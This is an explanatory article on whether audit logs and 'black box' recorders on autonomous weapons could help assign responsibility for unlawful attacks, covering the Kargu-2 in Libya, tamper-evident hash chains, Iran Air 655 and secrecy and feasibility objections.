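# Audit logs and "black boxes" for autonomous weapons

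## Responsibility for an unlawful attack, and what a recorder is

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Because no operator picks the individual target, some lawyers and campaigners want these weapons to record what they detect, their settings and the commands people give them, so that investigators can work out who should be held responsible for an unlawful attack. Such a recorder is often called a "black box", after the flight recorders of civil aviation. States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which decides by consensus and meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty.

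### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, during the Libyan civil war, forces of the Government of National Accord in Tripoli, backed by Turkish equipment and advisers, launched an offensive against the forces of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which reported to the Security Council on breaches of the arms embargo, wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge to its target. According to the Panel, these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

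The Panel did not report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, although several news outlets took this for the first killing by an autonomous robot. The Panel wrote "or", so either a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted aircraft could have made any given strike. Its mention of "significant casualties" in the next paragraph refers to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems. In the passage on the Kargu-2, the Panel gave no evidence for the programming except a reference to an infographic on the weapon.

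Turkish officials and the manufacturer, STM, disputed the account. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), anonymous military sources confirmed that Kargu-2s had operated in Libya several times, but said the drones flew themselves only to the target area, where operators decided on each strike. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied autonomous attacks but acknowledged that the capability was technically possible. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported STM's denial.

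Nobody outside could check any of this. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová, reproduces interviews with two specialists who read the Panel's report differently. Zachary Kallenborn thought the text heavily implied that machine learning had guided the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the drone could work autonomously but saw no proof that it had, and noted that howitzers and long-range missiles had struck the same forces. Kallenborn also observed that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not it is operating autonomously. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly argued in *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* that people on the ground could hardly have told whether the drones had a link to an operator, and that even taking the hardware apart would not always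 reveal what it can do. In May 2026 STM (2026) advertised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by 20 Kargus at a Turkish military exercise, but that is a seller's claim about the current product and does not clarify what happened in the Libyan strikes.

Under some definitions, the mode in which a weapon is used hardly matters to whether it counts as autonomous. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) counts any weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of elements for a possible agreement, characterises "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), the UN's term, in much the same way, and includes systems whose target parameters a human operator sets. On 4 September 2026, hours before the group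 adopted its final report, the Chair stated for the record that the characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. On that reading, a Kargu-2 that could identify, select and attack targets without human intervention would count as a LAWS even if an operator had approved every strike in Libya. Responsibility for a particular strike, however, depends on the mode the drone was in, who chose that mode and what they knew at the time.

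### How the law assigns responsibility

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm in relation to the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. These duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals. An attack that violates them can give rise to responsibility under either or both of two frameworks.

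A state is responsible for conduct that breaches one of its international obligations and can be attributed to the state, as the acts of its soldiers can. Bo and colleagues, working from the articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, stress that a state can be responsible even if its agents were not at fault and no damage occurred, unless the obligation requires fault or damage. The framework covers every rule of IHL, including duties that apply in peacetime while engineers are still developing the weapon. A responsible state must stop the violation and make reparation. It remains unsettled whether an unintended, harmful malfunction is a breach.

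Individual criminal responsibility is narrower, covering only war crimes, meaning certain serious violations, and a prosecutor has to prove a state of mind as well as an act. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon intending to hit civilians, or knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm, could be convicted. Lawyers disagree on whether recklessness is enough. International law does not make a failure to take precautions a crime in itself, which matters because carelessness is a more likely cause than malice when a machine picks the wrong target.

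Commanders can be criminally responsible for crimes they order or help carry out. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they can also be responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it.

Both frameworks presuppose that someone investigates the facts. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for and prosecute people suspected of grave breaches, the most serious violations, and to suppress all other violations. Customary law requires states to investigate war crimes that their own forces may have committed. The GGE on LAWS's draft would have states ensure "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents with LAWS that may involve violations. In current practice, the armed force that carried out an attack usually investigates it internally and holds most of the evidence.

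### The dispute over an accountability gap

Critics doubt that even an honest investigation would find anyone to hold responsible. *Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that the weapon has no intentions and cannot experience punishment. Its operator would be guilty only in the rare case of deliberate misuse, and a programmer or manufacturer may not have foreseen the act.

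Human Rights Watch argued that command responsibility fails too, although it looks more promising because a weapon that acts by itself resembles a subordinate. The doctrine requires an underlying crime, and a machine cannot commit one because it has no guilty mind. Even if a court disregarded that problem, the commander might have lacked the technical knowledge to anticipate the attack, or been unable to stop it because communications had failed or events had moved too fast.

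Suits for compensation would face other obstacles. In the United States, immunities protect the armed forces and their contractors from most such claims, and a plaintiff would struggle to prove a defect in complex software. A no-fault scheme could pay victims but would not condemn anyone. The organisation concluded that states should ban the weapons.

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, took the opposite view in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). Nasu argued that commanders are always accountable for the means they employ, including weapons that operate unsupervised. They can meet their obligations by confining such a weapon to areas where they expect no civilians and have taken every feasible precaution to keep civilians out. If they deploy a drone that they know cannot recognise wounded or surrendering fighters, they may in effect have ordered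 that no one be spared, which the law already forbids. On this argument, the unlawful act is a human's decision to deploy the weapon.

Nasu and Human Rights Watch address different questions. Nasu argues convincingly that somebody always owes the duties. Human Rights Watch asked whether a criminal court could convict anyone when everyone involved had acted with ordinary competence and civilians still died, and Nasu does not identify anyone who could be convicted in that case. State responsibility narrows the gap because it does not generally depend on a guilty mind, but it does not punish individuals.

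A record would help with some of these difficulties but not others, such as the machine's lack of a guilty mind. Logs of earlier misidentifications could show that a commander should have known the weapon was unreliable, and could help a plaintiff prove a defect.

### Logs, recorders and two kinds of traceability

Discussions of the subject run several ideas together, and a weapon may satisfy one of them while failing another.

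| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Audit log | A time-ordered record of a system's inputs, settings, outputs and human commands |
| Recorder ("black box") | A protected device that keeps an audit log through a crash or attack |
| Tamper-evident | Built so that investigators can detect later changes to a record |
| Technical traceability | The ability to reconstruct how engineers built a system and how it reached a given output |
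| Traceability to persons | The ability to link a weapon's effect to the people whose decisions produced it |
| Explainability | The degree to which people can understand why a system produced an output |

"Black box" is an awkward name for a recorder, because computer scientists also use the term for an algorithm whose workings nobody can follow. A weapon could be fitted with a recorder because it runs such an algorithm.

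Suppose a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target, destroys a bus full of civilians. Its log holds the software version, the camera image, the label "armoured vehicle" and the time of the attack. An engineer who runs the same image through the same software gets the same label, so technical traceability is good. But the crew shared a single login, and no entry shows who drew the search area across a public road or who approved it. Investigators can therefore trace the attack to a console but not to a person. A signed paper order would have provided the missing traceability to persons. Explainability may also be missing, if the engineer can reproduce the error but cannot tell what about the bus caused it.

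Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the word "traceable" in the UN text, and states have disagreed over it. The word alone does not make clear which kind of traceability a rule would require. Bo and colleagues expect that digital logs could help investigators connect conduct to particular people, and they also want states to identify technical features that affect whether responsibility can be traced back to humans. They add that the practical effects of autonomy on such tracing "are not well understood".

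### How far the flight-recorder analogy goes

Flight recorders are an appealing model for weapon recorders because they survive crashes that kill everyone on board, and investigators have used them for decades to reconstruct a flight's last minutes. Supporters of weapon recorders usually want them to help establish responsibility, but the rules for flight recorders serve a different purpose. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, adopted by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Courts may still pursue blame in separate proceedings, but Annex 13 restricts the release of cockpit voice recordings for other uses. The reasoning is that crews speak more openly to an investigator who is not building a case against them.

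The regime does not cover military aircraft, because Article 3 of the Chicago Convention limits the treaty to civil aircraft and classes aircraft used in military, customs and police services as state aircraft. Air forces still fit recorders and hold their own inquiries under national rules, and their governments decide how much to disclose.

Some of the engineering behind flight recorders carries over to weapons, although a Kargu-2 destroys itself when it works as intended. Aviation's system for investigating crashes is harder to transfer. After an airliner crashes, the state where it came down normally leads the investigation, and the states of registry, operation, design and manufacture can send representatives. An equivalent for weapons would require the country under attack to examine the attacker's sensor data, with the attacker's help, during a war. A soldier who expects the recorder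 to provide evidence for the prosecution also has a reason to keep it switched off, which an airline pilot mostly lacks under Annex 13. The aviation precedent therefore supports using recorders to help armed forces find and repair faults more strongly than it supports using them to hold people responsible.

### Four premises

Without the analogy, the case for recorders as instruments of accountability rests on four premises:

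1. Nobody can assign responsibility for an attack without reconstructing what happened.
2. Autonomy removes the human witnesses to the targeting decision.
3. A record can take the place of those witnesses.
4. The record will reach someone able and willing to act on it.

The need to reconstruct what happened is hard to dispute, but it is greater in a criminal trial, where the prosecutor must show what one person knew, than in a claim against a state.

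When an AWS carries out an attack, some witness testimony is lost, but not all. As Bo and colleagues explain, the user may not know at the moment of activation what or whom the weapon will strike, or exactly where and when. They can describe the settings they chose and the result they expected, but may not be able to describe the target as a pilot who saw it could. Testers, planners and the officer who authorised the mission can still testify, and if Nasu is right that the decision to deploy is what counts, their testimony matters most. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the campaign for a treaty on these weapons, goes further and makes meaningful human control a precondition of any accountability. If that is correct, a perfect record of a strike that nobody controlled would show that nobody was responsible for it.

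Whether a record can replace the missing witness depends on what it contains, whether an investigator can trust it, and whether it reaches someone able and willing to act on it. The first two are partly engineering problems, but the third is political, and the Libyan case is not encouraging. If the Kargu-2s had kept logs, the logs would have belonged to the forces that launched them or to the Turkish advisers beside them, and the UN Panel of Experts on Libya listed Turkey as responsible for sending the drones in breach of the embargo. The Panel had already asked for much more ordinary records, the flight manifests and air waybills of companies flying suspected military cargo to Haftar's side, and received only a few from theSTATES it wrote to.

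## What must be recorded, and what the record can prove

### Who would record what, and for whom

The existing proposals differ widely on what a log should contain, because their authors had different readers in mind, from treaty inspectors to insurers.

Gubrud and Altmann wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* for treaty inspectors. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists and other academics, published the working paper in May 2013. It proposed a ban on autonomous weapons, with an exception for some defences against incoming missiles and shells. Inspectors could hardly confirm that a drone had no autonomous mode, since adding one might take only a software change. Gubrud and Altmann therefore wanted states to be able to prove, after an attack, that a human had controlled it. Most of the recorders they proposed would be on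 remotely operated weapons, which the treaty would still allow.

For each engagement, the state would keep a record of the video and data the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands the console received, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. A "glass box", so called because its hardware and software would be open to inspection, would hold only the time of the command and a short code computed from that record. Inspectors would collect these short codes. A second box on the weapon would note when the weapon fired, since a shot fired before the command could not have been caused by it.

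Bo and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), writing with military investigators in mind, took up the glass box idea and added "decision logs" of who decided what, when and where. They argued that a weapon whose features prevent an effective investigation probably conflicts with IHL. Two of them, Boulanin and Bo, developed the point in a 2023 blog article, *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems*, which called for traceability to persons and suggested that rules could require mechanisms for recording decisions.

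The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL, hosted that article, but its own position is less specific. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a draft requirement of traceability and explainability. It also proposes two provisions that restrict what these weapons may target, but neither mentions recording. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) does not cover accountability and refers readers to the SIPRI report.

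The best-known recorder design comes from civilian robotics. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, argued that robots and autonomous systems should continuously record sensor and internal status data, as aircraft do. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot disturb the robot, and every recorder must hold the name and contact details of a responsible person. Once the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Apart from housekeeping such as times and checksums, every field for operational data is optional, including camera images and the robot's reasons for its decisions, so an arms manufacturer could comply with a similar standard and still deliver an almost empty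 log.

In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), Falco, Shneiderman, Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues proposed audit trails for automated systems in fields such as transport, health care and finance. They wanted companies to publish the data in anonymised form. According to Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021), they relied on insurers, courts and customers, rather than government mandates, to push companies into adopting the scheme. That pressure would be much weaker on an army, which does not need an insurer's approval to launch a strike. Falco and colleagues also cautioned that people would still have to collect testimony and forensic evidence and interpret them together with the black box data.

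### Making a log tamper-evident

Since the attacking force will usually hold the log, outsiders need a way to tell whether anyone has altered it. A cryptographic hash function, written H, can provide one. It turns data of any length into a short code. The same data always gives the same code, and if the function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct different data that gives that code too. A hash chain links the entries of a log by including the previous code in each new one:

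h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

It works as follows:

1. The recorder starts from an agreed value, h(0).
2. When it writes the first entry, it computes h(1) from h(0) and that entry.
3. It computes h(2) from h(1) and the second entry, and continues in the same way down the log.
4. At set times it sends the latest code to an outside party, which stores it with the date.
5. An investigator who later receives the log recomputes all the codes and compares the result with the stored one.

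Suppose an officer rewrites entry 3 of a log with 50 entries. This changes h(3), which changes h(4), and so on up to h(50), which no longer matches the code that the outside party holds. Deleting or reordering entries has the same effect. Without the outside party, the officer could recompute the last 48 codes and nobody would notice. The draft standard by Winfield and colleagues has this weakness because it protects each record only with a non-cryptographic checksum, which can catch accidental damage but which a forger could recompute.

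The outside party learns nothing about the weapon or the attack. Anyone who stole the codes would get only "strings of gibberish", as Gubrud and Altmann put it. Their scheme computes a separate code for each engagement, whereas in a chain one stored code covers everything before it.

A matching code proves that the log has not changed since the recorder sent the code, but not that the entries were true. If a sensor reported the wrong position, the chain preserves that error. The chain cannot reveal an event that the recorder never logged, and it does not protect entries made after the last code was sent, which may include the seconds before impact. If an army reports that it has lost the log, investigators can use the code to show that the log existed, but not to reconstruct it.

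Carmakers already face the problem of unlogged events. In *A Distributed 'Black Box' Audit Trail Design Specification*, Falco and Siegel (2020) explain that a car can be reprogrammed without many of its computers registering the change, so that the recorded software version differs from the one running. They propose that the car's computers regularly report codes for their software to a ledger that the manufacturer can check. A similar scheme for weapons, with codes computed from the software itself, could show whether a weapon attacked with the software that military lawyers had approved. This matters because, according to the ICRC (2026), states must review a weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or attacks targets.

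### An invented example: a strike on an ambulance

In this hypothetical case, a commander orders a search for truck-mounted rocket launchers, and an operator launches a loitering munition. At 14:27 it strikes an ambulance and kills the four people inside. The log survives because the munition transmitted it during the flight.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Software version | 4.2, with a code matching the approved version |
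| Target profile | Truck-mounted rocket launcher, minimum score 0.85 |
| Area and time limits | A rectangle of 3 km by 2 km, from 14:00 to 14:40 |
| Sensor frames | Camera and infrared images from the last 20 seconds, with position |
| Classification scores | Launcher 0.91, lorry 0.07, ambulance 0.02 |
| Operator commands | Launch at 14:02, no command to abort |

These entries are compatible with at least four explanations.

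If the munition stayed inside the rectangle and attacked within the time limit, but the area field shows that the rectangle included the only road to a field hospital, the commander who approved it may have made the error. The log does not show whether the commander knew about the hospital, so investigators would need the maps and messages that reached headquarters that morning.

An operator's error would appear as a mismatch between the order and the settings, for example if the commander had ended the search at 14:20 and the operator typed 14:40. The operator may also have failed to abort. To establish that, investigators need a record of what was on the operator's screen and whether the link was working, and the log above contains neither. This is why Gubrud and Altmann wanted to record the data presented to the operator. The log also has to identify a person, not just a console. Bengio,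 Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, list "traceable identity" separately from "auditability".

A design fault is more likely if the settings match the order and the images plainly show a red cross. Engineers can run the stored images through version 4.2. If they get 0.91 again, the fault lies in the software or in the testing that approved it. If they get a different score, they should examine the munition's hardware and check whether someone altered the software after approval.

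Enemy deception might make fields in the log contradict each other. Suppose the recorded position is inside the rectangle, but the images show a bridge that stands five kilometres away. The enemy may have broadcast false satellite navigation signals (spoofing), which the ICRC lists among the dangers of using these weapons in war. A log with positions but no images would have supported the false conclusion that the munition stayed within its limits.

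The explanations can also overlap, for instance if the commander launched despite warnings about spoofing. Bo and colleagues expect the complexity of these weapons to make it harder to tell a design defect from a user's malicious intent or from systemic negligence by the state.

Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016), in *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, examined a comparable case in which a drone enters restricted airspace. In one hypothetical log, the pilot keeps sending the command "go left". In another, she sends it once, and the drone keeps going left when it should then hover. To tell the cases apart, investigators must know how the drone should behave, which they learn from its design, not from the log. To complete a more detailed log, the researchers had to add three entries about the pilot's intentions. No technical system could have recorded these, so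 someone would have to ask the pilot, who might lie. They also noted that a log captures only the kinds of events its designers expected.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 allows a direct comparison between recorded data and human witnesses. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down the Airbus on its scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner and recorded the data, but Captain William Rogers decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous attack.

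Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and accelerating towards the ship, and that it had transmitted a code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared these reports with the ship's data tapes. The airliner had climbed continuously since take-off. When Rogers fired, it was at about 12,000 feet, flying at about 380 knots and transmitting a civilian code. The inquiry thought that the crew had probably picked up the military code from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield. It attributed the other errors largely to stress and to the crew's unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack they expected.

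The Navy disciplined no one. Rogers kept his command until 1989 and later received the Legion of Merit for his service as captain. In 1996 the United States agreed, without accepting legal liability, to pay $131.8 million to settle a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. That sum included $61.8 million for the families of Iranian victims.

The tapes were clearly better evidence than the crew's accounts of what the aircraft did. Without them, investigators might have believed the sailors who remembered a diving fighter. But the tapes did not show why the crew misread correct data on their own screens, and the inquiry depended on interviews to explain that. The accurate record also did not lead to punishment, because the Navy concluded that Rogers had honestly believed his ship was under attack. The case therefore supports the premise that a record can replace witnesses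 when the question is what the target did, but not when it is what the people involved were thinking.

A log from an autonomous weapon could also be less reliable than the Vincennes tapes. The ship's sensors were accurate, so investigators could use their data to correct the crew's mistaken testimony. In an autonomous weapon, the targeting software and the log rely on the same sensors, so a false reading would distort both.

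### Recording a neural network's output does not explain it

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that a recorder of a robot's internal states would let investigators "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". The claim concerns a robot with an "ethical governor", a component that reasons about what the robot should do. It is plausible if engineers wrote the governor's rules by hand, because the log could list the rule that applied. A neural network instead learns from examples, and its internal states are a very large set of numbers. Investigators might not know what those numbers meant even if a recorder stored them all. Boulanin and Bo point out that neither programmers nor users can fully understand how current target recognition software learns to recognise a type of target.

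In the ambulance case, investigators cannot tell from the score of 0.91 whether the network reacted to the equipment on the roof, the heat of the engine or something else. Engineers could test this by masking the roof in the stored image, running the software again and seeing whether the score falls. That would be good evidence of what caused the error, even without a full explanation of the network. They can run this test only if the recorder kept the original images and the exact software, so the inputs are more valuable to an investigator than the scores.

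Opacity may also matter less for assigning responsibility than for engineering. A court would mainly want to know whether anyone could have foreseen the error, for instance from tests in which the software confused ambulances with launchers. This is harder to settle if the network passed every test, because nobody may be able to say whether a reasonable further test would have exposed the fault. Boulanin and Bo suggest that states could prohibit technical features that make it impossible to trace the cause of an incident, possibly including unexplainable algorithms. The ICRC wants explainability so that lawyers reviewing a weapon can anticipate how it will behave.

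### Intent and recklessness

Bo and colleagues report that experts disagree about how autonomy affects proof of a suspect's state of mind. Some expect that tracing harm through complex code to what a human intended will become harder. Others argue that it will become easier, because the weapon carries out the intentions its users entered as settings.

The second view is convincing for clear cases. A log showing the target profile "truck-mounted rocket launcher" would be evidence that the commander did not mean to hit an ambulance, and it could clear a suspect. A profile that covered every vehicle on a hospital road would be evidence against whoever chose it.

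Recklessness is harder to prove. Suppose the console warned that the software performs poorly near buildings, and the operator dismissed the warning within a second. The log would prove that the warning appeared and that someone dismissed it, but not that the operator read it and accepted the risk. A prosecutor would have to argue that from training records, weapon manuals, messages and testimony. Even then the case might fail, given the dispute over whether recklessness is enough for a conviction.

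### Recording human choices before launch

Because of these difficulties, some argue that the most useful record is one that people make before launch. Under the ICRC's reading of the law, which supports this view, users of an autonomous weapon do not choose the particular strike, so they must ensure in advance that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be proportionate. Much of the legal judgement that investigators need to examine would therefore take place before launch.

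The British government made a similar point in a 2018 statement to the GGE, quoted by Bo and colleagues. It called for "an auditable trail of the decision makers" and a record of their assessments of whether the weapon suited the theatre or phase of operations. In the ambulance case, such a record would show who chose the rectangle and the 40 minutes, what they had been told about the hospital, which test results they had seen and whether a legal adviser objected. It would be better evidence of what the commander knew than anything the munition could record.

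People may not be candid in such files because they know an investigator may read them. They can easily paste in a standard sentence stating that no civilians are expected in the area. A hash chain would stop anyone from rewriting the file after the strike, but it would not prevent misleading statements in the original. The file also could not show that the munition had left its area or misidentified an ambulance as a launcher.

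Records from before launch are therefore stronger evidence against commanders, while flight logs are stronger evidence of faults in the weapon. Bo and colleagues think that violations involving autonomous weapons may increasingly result from collective failures rather than one person's intentional crime. They recommend frequent administrative investigations, which can examine conduct that falls short of a war crime. Files from many missions would help these investigations. If forty files contained the same sentence about civilians, investigators would have reason to doubt that anyone had checked.

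## Military objections on secrecy, security and feasibility

An armed force might accept that logs would be good evidence but still refuse to keep them, on the grounds that they would reveal secrets, that an enemy could use them to defeat the weapon, or that the weapon has no practical way to deliver them. At least one state has formally stated part of the secrecy objection. The security objection comes mainly from technical advisers, and the feasibility objection is largely inferred from how these weapons work.

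### Secrecy

On 4 September 2026 Turkey's delegate read out the understandings on which Turkey would join the consensus on the GGE's final report. According to the United Nations transcript, one was that nobody should read the report "as requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". Another was that the report does not affect states' ability to pursue legitimate research, development and industrial activities. Turkey has its own industry to protect, which includes the maker of the Kargu-2.

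This statement is about how engineers build a weapon, not what it does in an attack. Investigators would want source code and training data for technical traceability, but the log of a single strike normally contains neither. Turkey could therefore record every attack in full without contradicting its reading of the report.

Analysts infer that the contents of logs create a broader secrecy problem. In the ambulance example, the infrared images would show an enemy how much detail the camera captures at a given distance. The search area would show where the commander expected to find rocket launchers, and might hint at who had reported them. The minimum score of 0.85 is in effect part of the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may attack. An enemy who had read a hundred such logs would know a good deal about the force's tactics.

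The usual reply is that keeping a log is different from disclosing it. Armed forces already hold classified records of their operations, and the US Navy could use the Vincennes tapes in its inquiry because the ship had recorded them. This does not fully remove the worry, because once a log exists, a court or a later government may demand it, or somebody may leak it.

### Who would be allowed to read the log

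Logs pose the least risk to secrecy when only internal investigators can read them. In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would require records of target selection data, decision logic, operators' actions and the commander whom the Defense Department had designated as accountable for the engagement. Department personnel with the necessary security clearance could audit the technology and data sources. This would reveal almost nothing to an enemy, but the department would be investigating itself.

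Cleared outsiders, such as legislators or judges, could check the department's work without making it public. U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would allow a little of this. It would create a central repository of incidents and require the department to give the congressional defence committees classified briefings on it at least twice a year. The briefings would cover trends, systemic risks and corrective actions, so the committees would not necessarily see the log of any particular strike.

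Kelly modelled the repository on aviation safety reporting, which collects mistakes and near misses so that others can learn from them. The department would have to report cases in which a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent, even if it never fired. These reports could matter in a later trial, because a commander who had seen ten of them could hardly claim that an eleventh error was unforeseeable. But the bill sets up the repository to find faults and improve weapons, which is the part of the aviation model that armed forces can adopt most easily. It does not mention discipline or prosecution.

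An international body would be the most independent reader of the logs, but also the hardest for states to accept. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme reduces how much states would have to reveal, because treaty inspectors would routinely hold only short codes computed from the records. In a dispute, the state could disclose the record of that one strike and keep the rest of its archive secret.

A state could also disclose only part of a record. The recorder would compute a separate code for each field, mixing in a random number so that nobody could guess the contents by trial, and include those codes in the hash chain. The state could then show investigators the time, the settings and the commander's name but provide only the codes for the infrared images. Investigators could confirm that nobody had altered the fields they saw. They still could not tell whether the munition had mistaken an ambulance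 for a launcher, because the images are the best evidence of that.

Secrecy is therefore a weak reason not to record at all, but a much better reason to limit who reads the record. The less connected a reader is to the army concerned, the stronger that reason becomes.

### Security

In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) warn developers to think carefully about how they expose the interfaces through which auditors' software reads a system's records, because an adversary might use them to learn how the algorithm works and then attack it. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence advised Congress and the president, and all 15 commissioners, including Horvitz, a computer scientist, approved the guidance as part of the commission's final report. The guidance is advice to government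 departments and not a position of the armed forces.

An open interface is more dangerous than a captured recorder if it lets the enemy submit new images for scoring. The enemy could submit a picture of a rocket launcher, then keep altering it slightly and resubmitting it until the score fell below 0.85. Crews could then paint their launchers to match. A recorder holds only past results, but these can be useful too. If one entry shows that the munition flew over a launcher covered in netting and scored it 0.62, the enemy has learned that netting works.

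The added risk from the recorder is easy to overstate, however, because an enemy who recovers an unexploded munition also gets its camera, its processor and perhaps its software, and can test them directly. The recorder mainly adds details of the mission, and of earlier missions if the weapon has flown before.

Horvitz and colleagues give their warning in the same passage where they recommend logging, so they evidently regard exposure as a problem to solve in the design. They want logs of how developers build and test a system, how it operates and how people use it, and they say developers must support forensic analysis when a criminal investigation requires it. They suggest, for example, a cryptographic access control that prevents operators from later denying what they did. In the bus example, where the crew shared a single login, investigators could have used such a control to identify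 who was at the console.

Engineers can limit what an enemy learns from a captured recorder in several ways. With public-key encryption, the recorder carries a key that can only encrypt data, and the key that decrypts it stays at headquarters. An enemy who opens the recorder can read only what is still in working memory. The recorder can also delete each entry once the base confirms it has received an intact copy. If the radio link works, the force can instead keep the log at the control station and store nothing on the weapon.

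All these measures also hinder outside investigators. People in the attacked country often have little but wreckage to examine. They could not read an encrypted recorder without the attacker's key, and an empty one would be useless. Better protection against the enemy therefore gives the attacking state more control over the evidence.

### Feasibility

A loitering munition would probably destroy any onboard recorder when it explodes. It could transmit its log during the flight instead, but enemy jamming may block the link, and units often keep radio silence because the enemy can locate a transmitter by its signal. Kelly's Senate bill allows for these difficulties by requiring records only "to the maximum extent practicable". Schiff's Senate bill has no such qualification in its clause on records.

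Suppose a munition flies for 30 minutes and writes 10 kilobytes of decision log per second. The full log would be 18 megabytes (144,000 kilobits), and a slow military link carrying 50 kilobits per second would need 48 minutes to send it.

| What the munition sends | Size | Time at 50 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Full decision log | 18 MB | 48 minutes |
| 20 camera images of 100 kB each | 2 MB | 5 minutes 20 seconds |
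| Summary | 20 kB | About 3 seconds |

Sending the log continuously helps but does not solve the problem, because the log grows at 80 kilobits per second and the link carries only 50. By impact, the munition would have sent 11.25 MB. If it sent the oldest entries first, the missing 6.75 MB would cover the last 11 minutes of the flight, the part investigators need most.

A 20 kB summary is much easier to deliver. It could hold the software version, the settings, the final position, the last classification scores and the operator's commands. But it would leave out the full images, so engineers could not rerun the software on them to find out why the munition mistook an ambulance for a launcher. Investigators also could not detect spoofing by comparing the images with the recorded position. The summary would also omit records of the vehicles that the munition examined and rejected, which might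 show whether it repeatedly confused ambulances with launchers. Since sending takes about three seconds, the summary would end at least three seconds before impact.

If the enemy jams the link completely, not even the summary arrives. This is the most serious form of the objection, because armies gain the most from autonomy where links fail. Attacks like those the UN Panel of Experts described in Libya would have the least human supervision and leave the fewest records.

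Schiff's Senate bill would deal with unrecordable attacks by restricting the attacks themselves. A drone that lost contact could not select and engage a target unless an authorised operator had selected it beforehand. This would make many such attacks illegal under American law, but it would also remove much of the army's reason for buying the weapon.

The objection applies mainly to munitions that destroy themselves. A drone that drops a bomb and flies home can bring its log back, as can a ship with an automatic air defence gun. At 18 MB per flight, a 64-gigabyte memory card would hold the logs of about 3,500 flights. The file that people complete before launch needs no link and stays at headquarters even if the munition is jammed. A sensible rule could require a full log from weapons that return. For weapons that do not, it could require a pre-launch file and, where a link exists, a summary.

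### What armed forces have accepted for themselves

Several armed forces have already promised some form of traceability. In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five principles for its use of AI, including that AI should be "traceable". This principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources and design procedures and documentation" (quoted in Horvitz et al.). NATO followed in October 2021 with a principle of "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications will be "appropriately understandable".

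The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States drafted in 2023, has similar wording. Under it, states should develop military AI with methods, data sources and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". The declaration is not legally binding. By September 2024, 54 states had endorsed it (West, 2024, *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*).

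These texts make it hard to argue that auditing itself is incompatible with military secrecy. But they concern technical traceability, mainly in how engineers develop a system. The American principle and the declaration do not mention a log of each attack, and both are written for auditors from within the armed forces. A state could comply fully with both without showing anything to outsiders.

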